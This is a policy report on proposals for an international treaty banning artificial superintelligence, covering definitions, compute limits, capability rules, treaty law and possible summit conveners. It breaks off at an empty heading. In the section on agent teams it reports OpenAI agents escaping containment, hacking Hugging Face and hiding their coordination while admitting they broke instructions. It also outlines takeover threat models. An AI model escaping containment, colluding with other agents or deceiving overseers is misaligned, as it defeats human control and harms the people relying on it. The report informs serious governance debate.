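# An international summit to prohibit superintelligence: feasibility, treaty requirements and the effects of failure

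## The proposal to ban superintelligence and how states make bans

The proposed superintelligence ban would forbid anyone to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. There is no public evidence that such a system exists. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and some legislators have asked governments to agree on an international ban, because a law in one country would not stop developers elsewhere. By early December 2026, no government had convened a summit for that purpose.

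### Superintelligence and the dispute over its dangers

The definition above comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition of October 2025. A program that beats every human at chess falls far short of it, and so does artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. *Superintelligent AI*, a campaign page from ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for a ban, instead defines the term as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The drafters of a treaty would have to choose whether to define superintelligence by skill, as the petition does, or by power.

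*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) names Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the leading companies openly pursuing superintelligence. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described it as above all "a superintelligence research company". ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), cites this remark in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* as a reason for governments to step in.

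The fear behind the ban starts from how developers make AI models. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the model's aims from those numbers or write new aims into them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that a system far more capable than its makers could pursue goals they never intended and permanently take control from them, with human extinction as a plausible result and no chance of a second attempt. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long held this view, but the worry extends well beyond the institute. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome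 at 10% or more, supposing that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey measures opinion and cannot settle who is right, but it does show that the concern is common within the field. Sceptics dispute several steps in the argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves, others doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence, and some researchers, as The Decoder reported, regard the warnings as exaggerated or even strategic.

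### From the pause letter to the campaigns of 2026

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. Some critics found the letter sensationalist, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thought it too weak and wanted an indefinite stop.

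Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had joined leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement did not commit signatories to any particular policy, which helps explain why it was easier to sign and why people building the technology did so.

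The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will proceed "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition, what legal instrument they should use, or which body would judge when scientists agree or the public consents. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to supply these details.

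During 2026 the campaign turned towards governments. ControlAI counts more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. Miotti wants states to combine national bans with a treaty, and to use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the treaty who tries to build superintelligence. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a Team Human petition led by online video creators, seeks only "a global slowdown through international agreements", which could leave superintelligence legal.

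### A pause, a conditional prohibition and a permanent ban

These demands differ most in how they end. A pause expires after a set time, and developers may then resume unless it is renewed, so those who want restraint to continue have to get it extended. A conditional prohibition stays in place until someone shows that its conditions hold, which is left to those who want to build. A permanent ban has no provision for lifting it. For example, the first article of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, with no expiry date and no test that would make such weapons acceptable later.

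What happens when states fail to agree matters a great deal, because international bodies often decide by consensus and often deadlock. A pause ends if states cannot agree to extend it, while a conditional prohibition stays in force until they agree to lift it. Negotiators who accept the same restrictions today may therefore still fight hard over whether to sign a pause or a conditional prohibition.

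The Statement on Superintelligence is a conditional prohibition, although some of its supporters resist even that description. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the institute, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, like those governments impose on other dangerous industries. That is fair if developers can meet the conditions within a reasonable time, but a prohibition lasting decades would affect companies much as a permanent ban would. Miotti sees no technical solution in prospect, and Scher and colleagues expect a halt that could last decades. They suggest demanding conditions for lifting it: a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems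 pursue the goals people intend), established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring.

### From declaration to treaty in force

A summit alone could not bring a ban into effect, whichever form governments chose. A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it, and states consent in stages.

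| Step | What happens | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments publish a shared political position | None |
| Negotiating mandate | States agree to open talks and settle their subject and forum | Starts the talks; no duty to accept the outcome |
| Adoption | Negotiating states fix the final text | None yet |
| Signature | A government signs the adopted text | A duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose |
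| Ratification | The state formally consents, often after a vote in parliament | Full duties, once the treaty is in force |
| National law | The state turns its duties into rules for companies and people | Reaches the developers themselves |
| Entry into force | The ratifications that the text requires have come in | The treaty binds its parties |

States have reached the stage in the top row of the table. On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly opened, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that week, in which President Trump also rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination and asked each country for measures it could take alone, including a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build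 better AI systems that in turn build better ones. A declaration that humans must keep control of AI does not prevent a government from allowing that research.

When a treaty requires ratification, signing it expresses a state's willingness to continue the process but does not establish its consent to be bound, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signatory must, however, refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that signed a superintelligence ban and then began a crash programme to build one before ratifying would struggle to justify its conduct under that rule. It would be arguable whether milder conduct, such as buying more chips, broke the rule. A state that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification according to *Terminology Relating to Treaties*, a glossary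 from DIRCO, the South African foreign ministry.

Even after states ratify a treaty, it may not bind them for a while. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties, distinguishes a "contracting State", which has consented to be bound, from a "party", for which the treaty is also in force. The drafters choose the threshold for entry into force. If the ban required only thirty ratifications, it could take effect early but without the United States and China. If it required both of them to ratify, neither would have to stop while the other continued, but either could block the treaty by not ratifying.

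National law matters more here than in many arms treaties because private companies do most of the work that a ban would stop. The first article of the draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires each state not to develop superintelligence itself, and to prohibit and prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so.

This process can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they concluded START, the 1991 treaty that cut their nuclear arsenals. Hardin writes that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. If they are right, negotiations as long as START's would take nearly all the time available.

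### Why a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses it

No world legislature can impose a ban on an unwilling country. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. Under Article 35, such a state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend it and the state expressly accepts it in writing. A country that stayed outside the ban would therefore not breach it by developing superintelligence, though the parties could still put pressure on that country, for example by refusing to sell it chips.

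The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues credit it with keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and acquired them too. The world has lived with those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues believe it could not live with even one exception to a superintelligence ban. Their draft therefore obliges parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop development in countries outside the agreement. People who think the danger is smaller can accept a treaty that allows some exceptions.

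A government can also accept a treaty's rules without joining it. Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest the same solution for AI.

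### Computing power and chips

Most detailed proposals for a ban are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The operations are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros.

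AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a standard number format for AI work. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with that speed, whoever made it, so negotiators can add up different chips in a single unit. FLOP measure the amount of computation done, while H100-equivalents measure how fast hardware can do it. A single H100 at full speed would take about 128 years to perform the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. Ten thousand of them would take less than five days, although real training runs take longer because chips seldom reach their full speed.

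Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Counting operations is more practical because a developer can estimate them in advance and an inspector can count chips. The chips are also expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

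However, compute is an imperfect measure of capability because methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, so a FLOP limit would permit more capable systems each year unless someone kept lowering it.

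### Three questions

Governments may not be able to hold a summit, because the country with many of the leading laboratories has rejected international control of AI. If they did meet and agree to a ban, it would still have to hold against secret projects, better algorithms and states that stayed outside. A failed summit might leave behind a declaration and working contacts for a second attempt, or it might convince each government that its rivals will never stop.

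## What exactly would be forbidden

Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone could switch off a superintelligence, so a ban that applied only once such a system existed would be useless to them. The treaty has to forbid something that comes earlier and that other governments can observe. Drafters have four options for what to ban: the system itself, training runs above a set amount of compute, AI models with certain dangerous capabilities, and activities such as using AI to build better AI.

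| What the treaty forbids | What an inspector examines | When a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Its performance compared with that of people | After it exists |
| Training above a compute limit | Chips and the operations they perform | Before or during training |
| Listed capabilities | Results of tests on the model | After training, if the tests are good enough |
| Activities such as recursive self-improvement | The work of researchers and their AI systems | While the work goes on |

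Existing proposals combine these approaches. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on a compute limit and restrictions on research. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, contains elements of all four. It is a national bill, but anyone drafting a treaty would face the same problems.

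### The system itself

The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under this definition, a developer could build a system that beats every expert at nine tasks in ten and still comply with a ban. Legislators can set a lower threshold, but then small changes of wording determine whether the ban covers ordinary products. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline by Sanders and Casar from early September, proposed to ban any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The ban would have covered AGI as well, because a system only had to equal human performance. The outline also did not specify whether "human" meant an average adult or the best expert in each field.

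The bill has a narrower test, covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. This part of the ban would therefore not cover an AGI that only equalled people. But whether a system beats people in "most" domains depends on how the domains are defined. Current models would be close to the threshold if the domains were mostly written examinations, and further from it if they were mostly projects that take months.

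The bill also treats as superintelligence any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Like ControlAI's definition, this one is based on power, so it would cover a dangerous system that wasn't good at everything. But no laboratory can safely test for this ability directly, so inspectors would have to test for lesser ones, such as breaking into computers. An earlier Senate bill, from September 2025, lists long-term autonomous operation alongside superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket's summary. Requiring autonomy would exempt a system that answers hard questions brilliantly but does nothing unless asked, even though its owner might need little extra work to turn it into an agent that acts on its own.

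None of these definitions can serve as the working rule, because a breach would become apparent only once the system existed. They are still worth including in a first article on the treaty's purpose, because parties could then object to a project that stayed within every numerical limit but was plainly aimed at superintelligence.

The US government has made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. President Trump announced at the UN General Assembly that AI would now be called "superintelligence" (The News International, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI*, 2026). An executive order of 29 September then told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for all AI, without changing AI's legal definition (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The term now covers even spam filters, so a summit to prohibit superintelligence sounds like an attempt to ban software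 that millions of people use at work. An American official could also praise "super intelligence" without endorsing AI that outperforms all humans. A treaty can define the term for legal purposes, but that would not help voters who hear only the name of the summit.

### A limit on training compute

Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval, would train under monitoring and could use only approved methods. Anyone could train a model below 10²² FLOP without approval. Sixteen H100 chips at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

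Some existing models were trained with more compute than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B used about five times the limit. The draft leaves existing models in service, so people could keep using both, but companies could not train another model on that scale, even one no more capable than those already available. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

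American bills put their lines higher:

| Training compute | Proposal | What happens at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring begin |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above this is forbidden |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work pauses until a new federal department has set rules |
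| 10²⁶ FLOP | Senate bill of September 2025 | A system above this counts as "advanced" |

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. A rule that began at 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of the company's models that year. Whether a threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered them depends on how far below 10²⁶ they were. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. Negotiators who relied on such estimates could therefore set a limit well above the models they meant to cover.

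The idea of a treaty based on compute predates the current campaign. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed one whose main provision was a global compute cap, with a ban on developing any AI system above it. The advantage of that design is simplicity, since it relies on a single number. Scher and colleagues keep a compute cap but no longer consider it sufficient on its own.

### How better methods erode the limit

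Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *r* every year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. That requirement falls to 10²² FLOP, the draft's monitoring threshold, when *r*ᵗ = 100, or *t* = ln 100 ÷ ln *r*.

With the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume, this takes about 4.2 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, which shortens the time to about 2.6 years. By then, anyone with sixteen chips could, in a week and without telling anyone, train a model that the treaty forbade when it was signed.

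By the same arithmetic, in 2.6 to 4.2 years a training run just under 10²⁴ operations, the limit at the top of the range, could achieve what takes 10²⁶ operations today. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶. A treaty with fixed limits and no control over methods could therefore let its members return to the 2026 frontier within a few years while complying fully.

Governments could keep lowering the limits, but not for long. If monitoring had to cover clusters of sixteen H100s at first, a threefold yearly gain would lower that to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

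This is why their draft restricts research as well as training. They also worry about sudden gains, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. Governments would have years to see steady gains weakening the treaty, but they might get hardly any warning of a discovery like the transformer. Researchers might also find a very different method that needed far less computing power, and a treaty built around large collections of chips would not stop it.

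The research ban would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would defeat the treaty's inspections. The draft exempts AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues compare the ban to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research, while admitting that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell what a researcher is working on.

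The boundary between safety research and forbidden work would be hard to draw, even for researchers who wanted to respect it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer, began largely as a way to make AI follow human wishes. It also made chatbots far more useful and helped to start the commercial race. A treaty that exempted all safety research would have allowed it, while one that banned everything with commercial value might have stopped it. Someone would have to judge individual projects, probably with incomplete information and under pressure from companies and governments with an interest in the decision.

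The erosion rates come from years in which laboratories hired freely, spent more each year and could test any idea on a large scale. A ban would change all of that. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on large training runs would probably slow the discovery of better methods too. If the yearly gain dropped from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold fall would take more than eleven years. But a limit on compute alone would also give every laboratory a strong reason to search for methods that get more from the training it was still allowed, and a research ban would have to counteract that incentive. Existing AI models would remain available to help with the search. Nobody can predict which effect would be stronger, so the treaty would need a way to revise its numbers without a new round of ratification.

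### Dangerous capabilities and "precursor" traits

A rule based on capabilities avoids the erosion problem, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous however little compute it took. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses such a rule. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one such trait. The bill lists six, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

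The article argues that this would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which says that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both statements are true, current models have at least two of the six forbidden traits. The article also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the rule covers any system that automates research, regardless of speed.

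The charge is largely right about the wording. Sanders and Casar might answer that they mean to remove the traits rather than the models, since their outline has the new department supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. This would work only if developers could reliably remove one ability from a model without harming the rest. That may be difficult for hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Supporters of the bill could also accept the charge, because they want to pause advanced AI and a rule that did not cover the strongest models in use would hardly achieve that.

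A treaty could not copy this approach unchanged. Almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence under some theory, and rival governments would each apply the phrase more strictly to the other side. The treaty would need a complete list of traits, with a specific test and a failing score for each. It would also have to cover companies that cannot predict a model's abilities and might learn only after training that they had broken the rule. The bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, according to Reason, so companies must guess how much doubt about an unfinished model counts as recklessness.

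Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, has long wanted a federal AI agency and accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, even one of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the plan when Sanders and Casar announced it, because he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. An international treaty, which the sponsors' outline directs the United States to seek, would address his objection to one country acting alone. It would not address his objection to permanence, though a conditional prohibition might.

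### Recursive self-improvement and other activities

Casar has since suggested a narrower ban. In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and called for a "skinny bill" on that subject alone. Such a ban would target the process that many people expect to lead to superintelligence, wherever it takes place and however much compute it uses. It would not affect most uses of AI in medicine, education and business.

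Defining where the process starts is difficult. The larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and, as Reason notes, never defines it. At one extreme, an engineer asks a model to fix a bug in the software that trains the next model. At the other, AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and train their successor, with no human decisions. Between the two, a human team sets the goals and AI agents do most of the work. A ban that covered even the bug fix would forbid routine practice at every large laboratory, while a ban on only full automation would permit the kind of acceleration that METR measured, because people at Anthropic still direct the research.

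The treaty could forbid any change to a model's training that no human has reviewed and approved. Inspectors could check for signatures and records, but a person who approves hundreds of machine-written changes a day has little real control over them. A limit on the share of research computing that AI agents may use would be harder to meet through paperwork alone, but inspectors would need access to the laboratories' most closely guarded work.

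Some legislators would rather monitor AI self-improvement before forbidding it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, announced by Rep. Whitesides's office, would have the US standards agency NIST track it. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would not stop self-improvement, but officials would have to define it in order to track it, and a treaty could use their definition.

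### Three hard cases

The four kinds of rule come apart when one applies them to systems that are powerful in unusual ways.

| | The system itself | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Listed capabilities | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superhuman mathematics system | Outside the ban | Depends on how its makers trained it | Outside, unless it can break codes or speed up AI research | Outside until someone sets it to work on AI |
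| A very large team of ordinary agents | Depends on whether the team counts as one system | Outside, if each model is | Inside only if testers examine the whole team | Inside if the team works on AI |
| An existing model improved without new training | Inside only if it becomes superintelligent | Outside | Inside if a new test finds a listed trait | Inside if the improvement counts as AI research |

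An AI system that outdoes every living mathematician but has no unusual skill at anything else would fall far short of superintelligence on any definition that requires breadth, and a treaty has little reason to forbid it for proving theorems. A compute limit would still forbid it if its training took more than 10²⁴ operations, unless the parties exempted it as a specialised tool. An exemption for mathematics would be risky, because modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are hard to solve and the design of learning algorithms is largely applied mathematics. The same system could be harmless in a university department but a serious breach in an AI laboratory, so restricting how it is used fits this case better than banning it outright.

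A team of agents poses the opposite problem. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. A company could run a hundred thousand copies of one, each no better than a competent employee, and together they might accomplish more than any human organisation. Training compute does not measure this, since the company trains the model once and can then copy it freely. Tests on a single copy would also miss it. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill. A treaty's definition of "system" should therefore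 include groups of agents that work together, and evaluators should test them in groups.

Scale matters most when the agents work on AI itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, laboratories could run vastly more of them than there are leading human researchers today. Better software and training data could then bring rapid progress without new chips, so progress would not have to wait for new factories. It is uncertain whether progress would keep accelerating, because each further improvement may be harder to find. A compute limit would still block the largest training runs, but the automated researchers might need only months to find ways around it.

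The third case needs no new training. Developers can let an old model reason for longer before it answers, or give it better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and split a job into parts. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of this in OpenAI's o-series models, which spend more computing power on thinking through each answer, and warned that their plan depends on the assumption that better AI requires heavy training. The sponsors' September outline addressed the problem by covering any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. This closes the gap, but it also makes developers responsible for improvements that strangers might discover years later, a heavy burden for anyone who has published a model's weights.

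Compute limits therefore fail in both cases that involve using models rather than training them. Scher and colleagues anticipated this in 2025. Their draft aims to stop progress before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, and they accept that if such a model already existed, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. METR's finding that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that models can already automate AI research, at least partly. A treaty negotiated in 2027 would probably need a compute limit to block new large models, repeated capability tests for the models that remain in service, and a rule against letting those models do AI research at scale. These measures would be considerably more intrusive than the cap Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023.

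### Whether anyone can show safety without building the thing

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, argued that nobody can show superintelligence to be safe without building it. This objection applies to every version of a conditional ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe. If they can't agree without evidence from a working superintelligence, the ban prevents its own condition from being met and is effectively permanent.

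Supporters of a ban reply that the evidence can be about methods rather than the finished system. Under the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting a ban, alignment researchers would first have to prove their techniques on weaker models. Engineers treat other dangerous technologies this way. They judge a reactor's design before it runs at full power by testing the parts and calculating how the whole will behave.

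The comparison depends on a theory that predicts the behaviour of the whole, and AI research does not have one yet. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people could not recover from a failure. If so, success on weaker models would be poor evidence about advanced ones, and Ball's objection is a strong one against the conditions they propose. From the same premise, they draw the opposite conclusion that if nobody can obtain good evidence in advance, building a superintelligence is an experiment on the whole world, and the people who want to run it should have to wait until someone finds a better way to judge it.

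A compromise would be to raise the limits in steps and require evidence of safety at each one. Developers could then learn from systems slightly stronger than those they already understood, and might use them to help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues think it would be an irresponsible gamble to rely on automated alignment research. Early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem, more capable ones would be more dangerous to use, and either might be pursuing aims of its own. A stepwise approach also requires knowing that the next step is small, but a given increase in compute does not bring a predictable increase in ability. People who think dangerous abilities emerge gradually can accept this approach as a reasonable answer to Ball, while those who expect them to appear abruptly will want the limit to stay where it is, even if that means forgoing the benefits of superintelligence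 for decades.

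## Who could convene the summit and how it could lead to a treaty

A treaty that combined compute limits, capability tests and a rule on automated research would be hard to negotiate, and the choice of convener would largely determine who attends the summit and what they can agree to. Possible conveners differ in whom they invite, what their mandate allows, how participants make decisions, and whether the states that build frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) would come.

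The United States and China matter far more than the rest. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries together have about 10%, according to findings by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

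| Convener | Who attends | What they can agree | How they decide | Would the US and China come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Governments and companies the host chooses | Political statements | Each government decides whether to sign | Both have come before |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 members | Recommendations, or the opening of treaty talks | One vote each, with two-thirds needed on important questions | Both are members but could boycott treaty talks |
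| UN Security Council | Fifteen members and invited speakers | Orders that bind every UN member | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, and each has a veto |
| G20 | Large economies | Political statements | Consensus | Usually |
| US–China meeting | The two governments, then others | Whatever both accept | Both must agree | Only if both want a deal |
| Coalition of middle powers | States that share the aim | A treaty among themselves | Rules of their own choosing, often a majority vote | Probably not at first |

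### Forums that already exist

The British government began the AI summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted later meetings, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host picks the theme and the guests. The Swiss government could put a prohibition on the agenda without anyone's permission, but the following host could drop it.

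The UN General Assembly can recommend a ban but cannot impose one. It can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, even if powerful states object, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, less than four months after those talks opened, 122 states voted to adopt the text. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks, and none has joined the treaty since. A superintelligence treaty negotiated this way could be ready quickly but exclude the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most.

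The Assembly already has a forum for discussing AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it set up through resolution 79/325. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. It took a long time to arrange. According to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Secretary-General António Guterres first warned the Assembly about AI in 2017, and governments agreed on a mandate only in 2024.

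Governments can exchange views at the Dialogue but have no authority to negotiate a treaty there. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The White House adviser whom the United States sent to Geneva spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Anyone seeking a majority in the Assembly for a ban would therefore need to reassure countries that fear missing out on AI altogether, perhaps partly by guaranteeing them access to existing models.

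The scientific panel has a three-year term, so it will outlast the Dialogue unless the Assembly extends the Dialogue's mandate. It has 40 members and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel warned that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it, but it declined to recommend policies because it thought this would politicise its work. The panel is unlikely to call for a prohibition, but someone would have to judge when scientists agree that a prohibition can be lifted, and the panel could do that.

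The Security Council has much stronger legal powers. By joining the UN, states agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, so a binding resolution could impose a ban on all of them without ratification. Resolution 1540, from 2004, is a partial precedent. It requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require governments to stop private companies from developing superintelligence. But any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto it.

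France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 to hear from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. These requests fall well short of a prohibition, but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, still told the Council that worries about control did not justify a pause or a "new global governance structure". An American veto of a binding ban is therefore close to certain for now. The Council would be more useful after Washington and Beijing had agreed on a ban. If the other permanent members went along, it could then extend the ban to every other country in a single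 vote.

At the same meeting, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make control of AI central to the G20 when the United Kingdom leads the group in 2027. He spoke of a single set of global standards rather than a ban. The G20 would have the advantage of bringing together the American and Chinese leaders, who are both expected to attend, along with those of India, Japan and the large European economies. They may not all come, since the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa. Although the G20 cannot bind its members, a summit could give negotiators a mandate to work out the details elsewhere.

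### Starting with two powers or with a coalition

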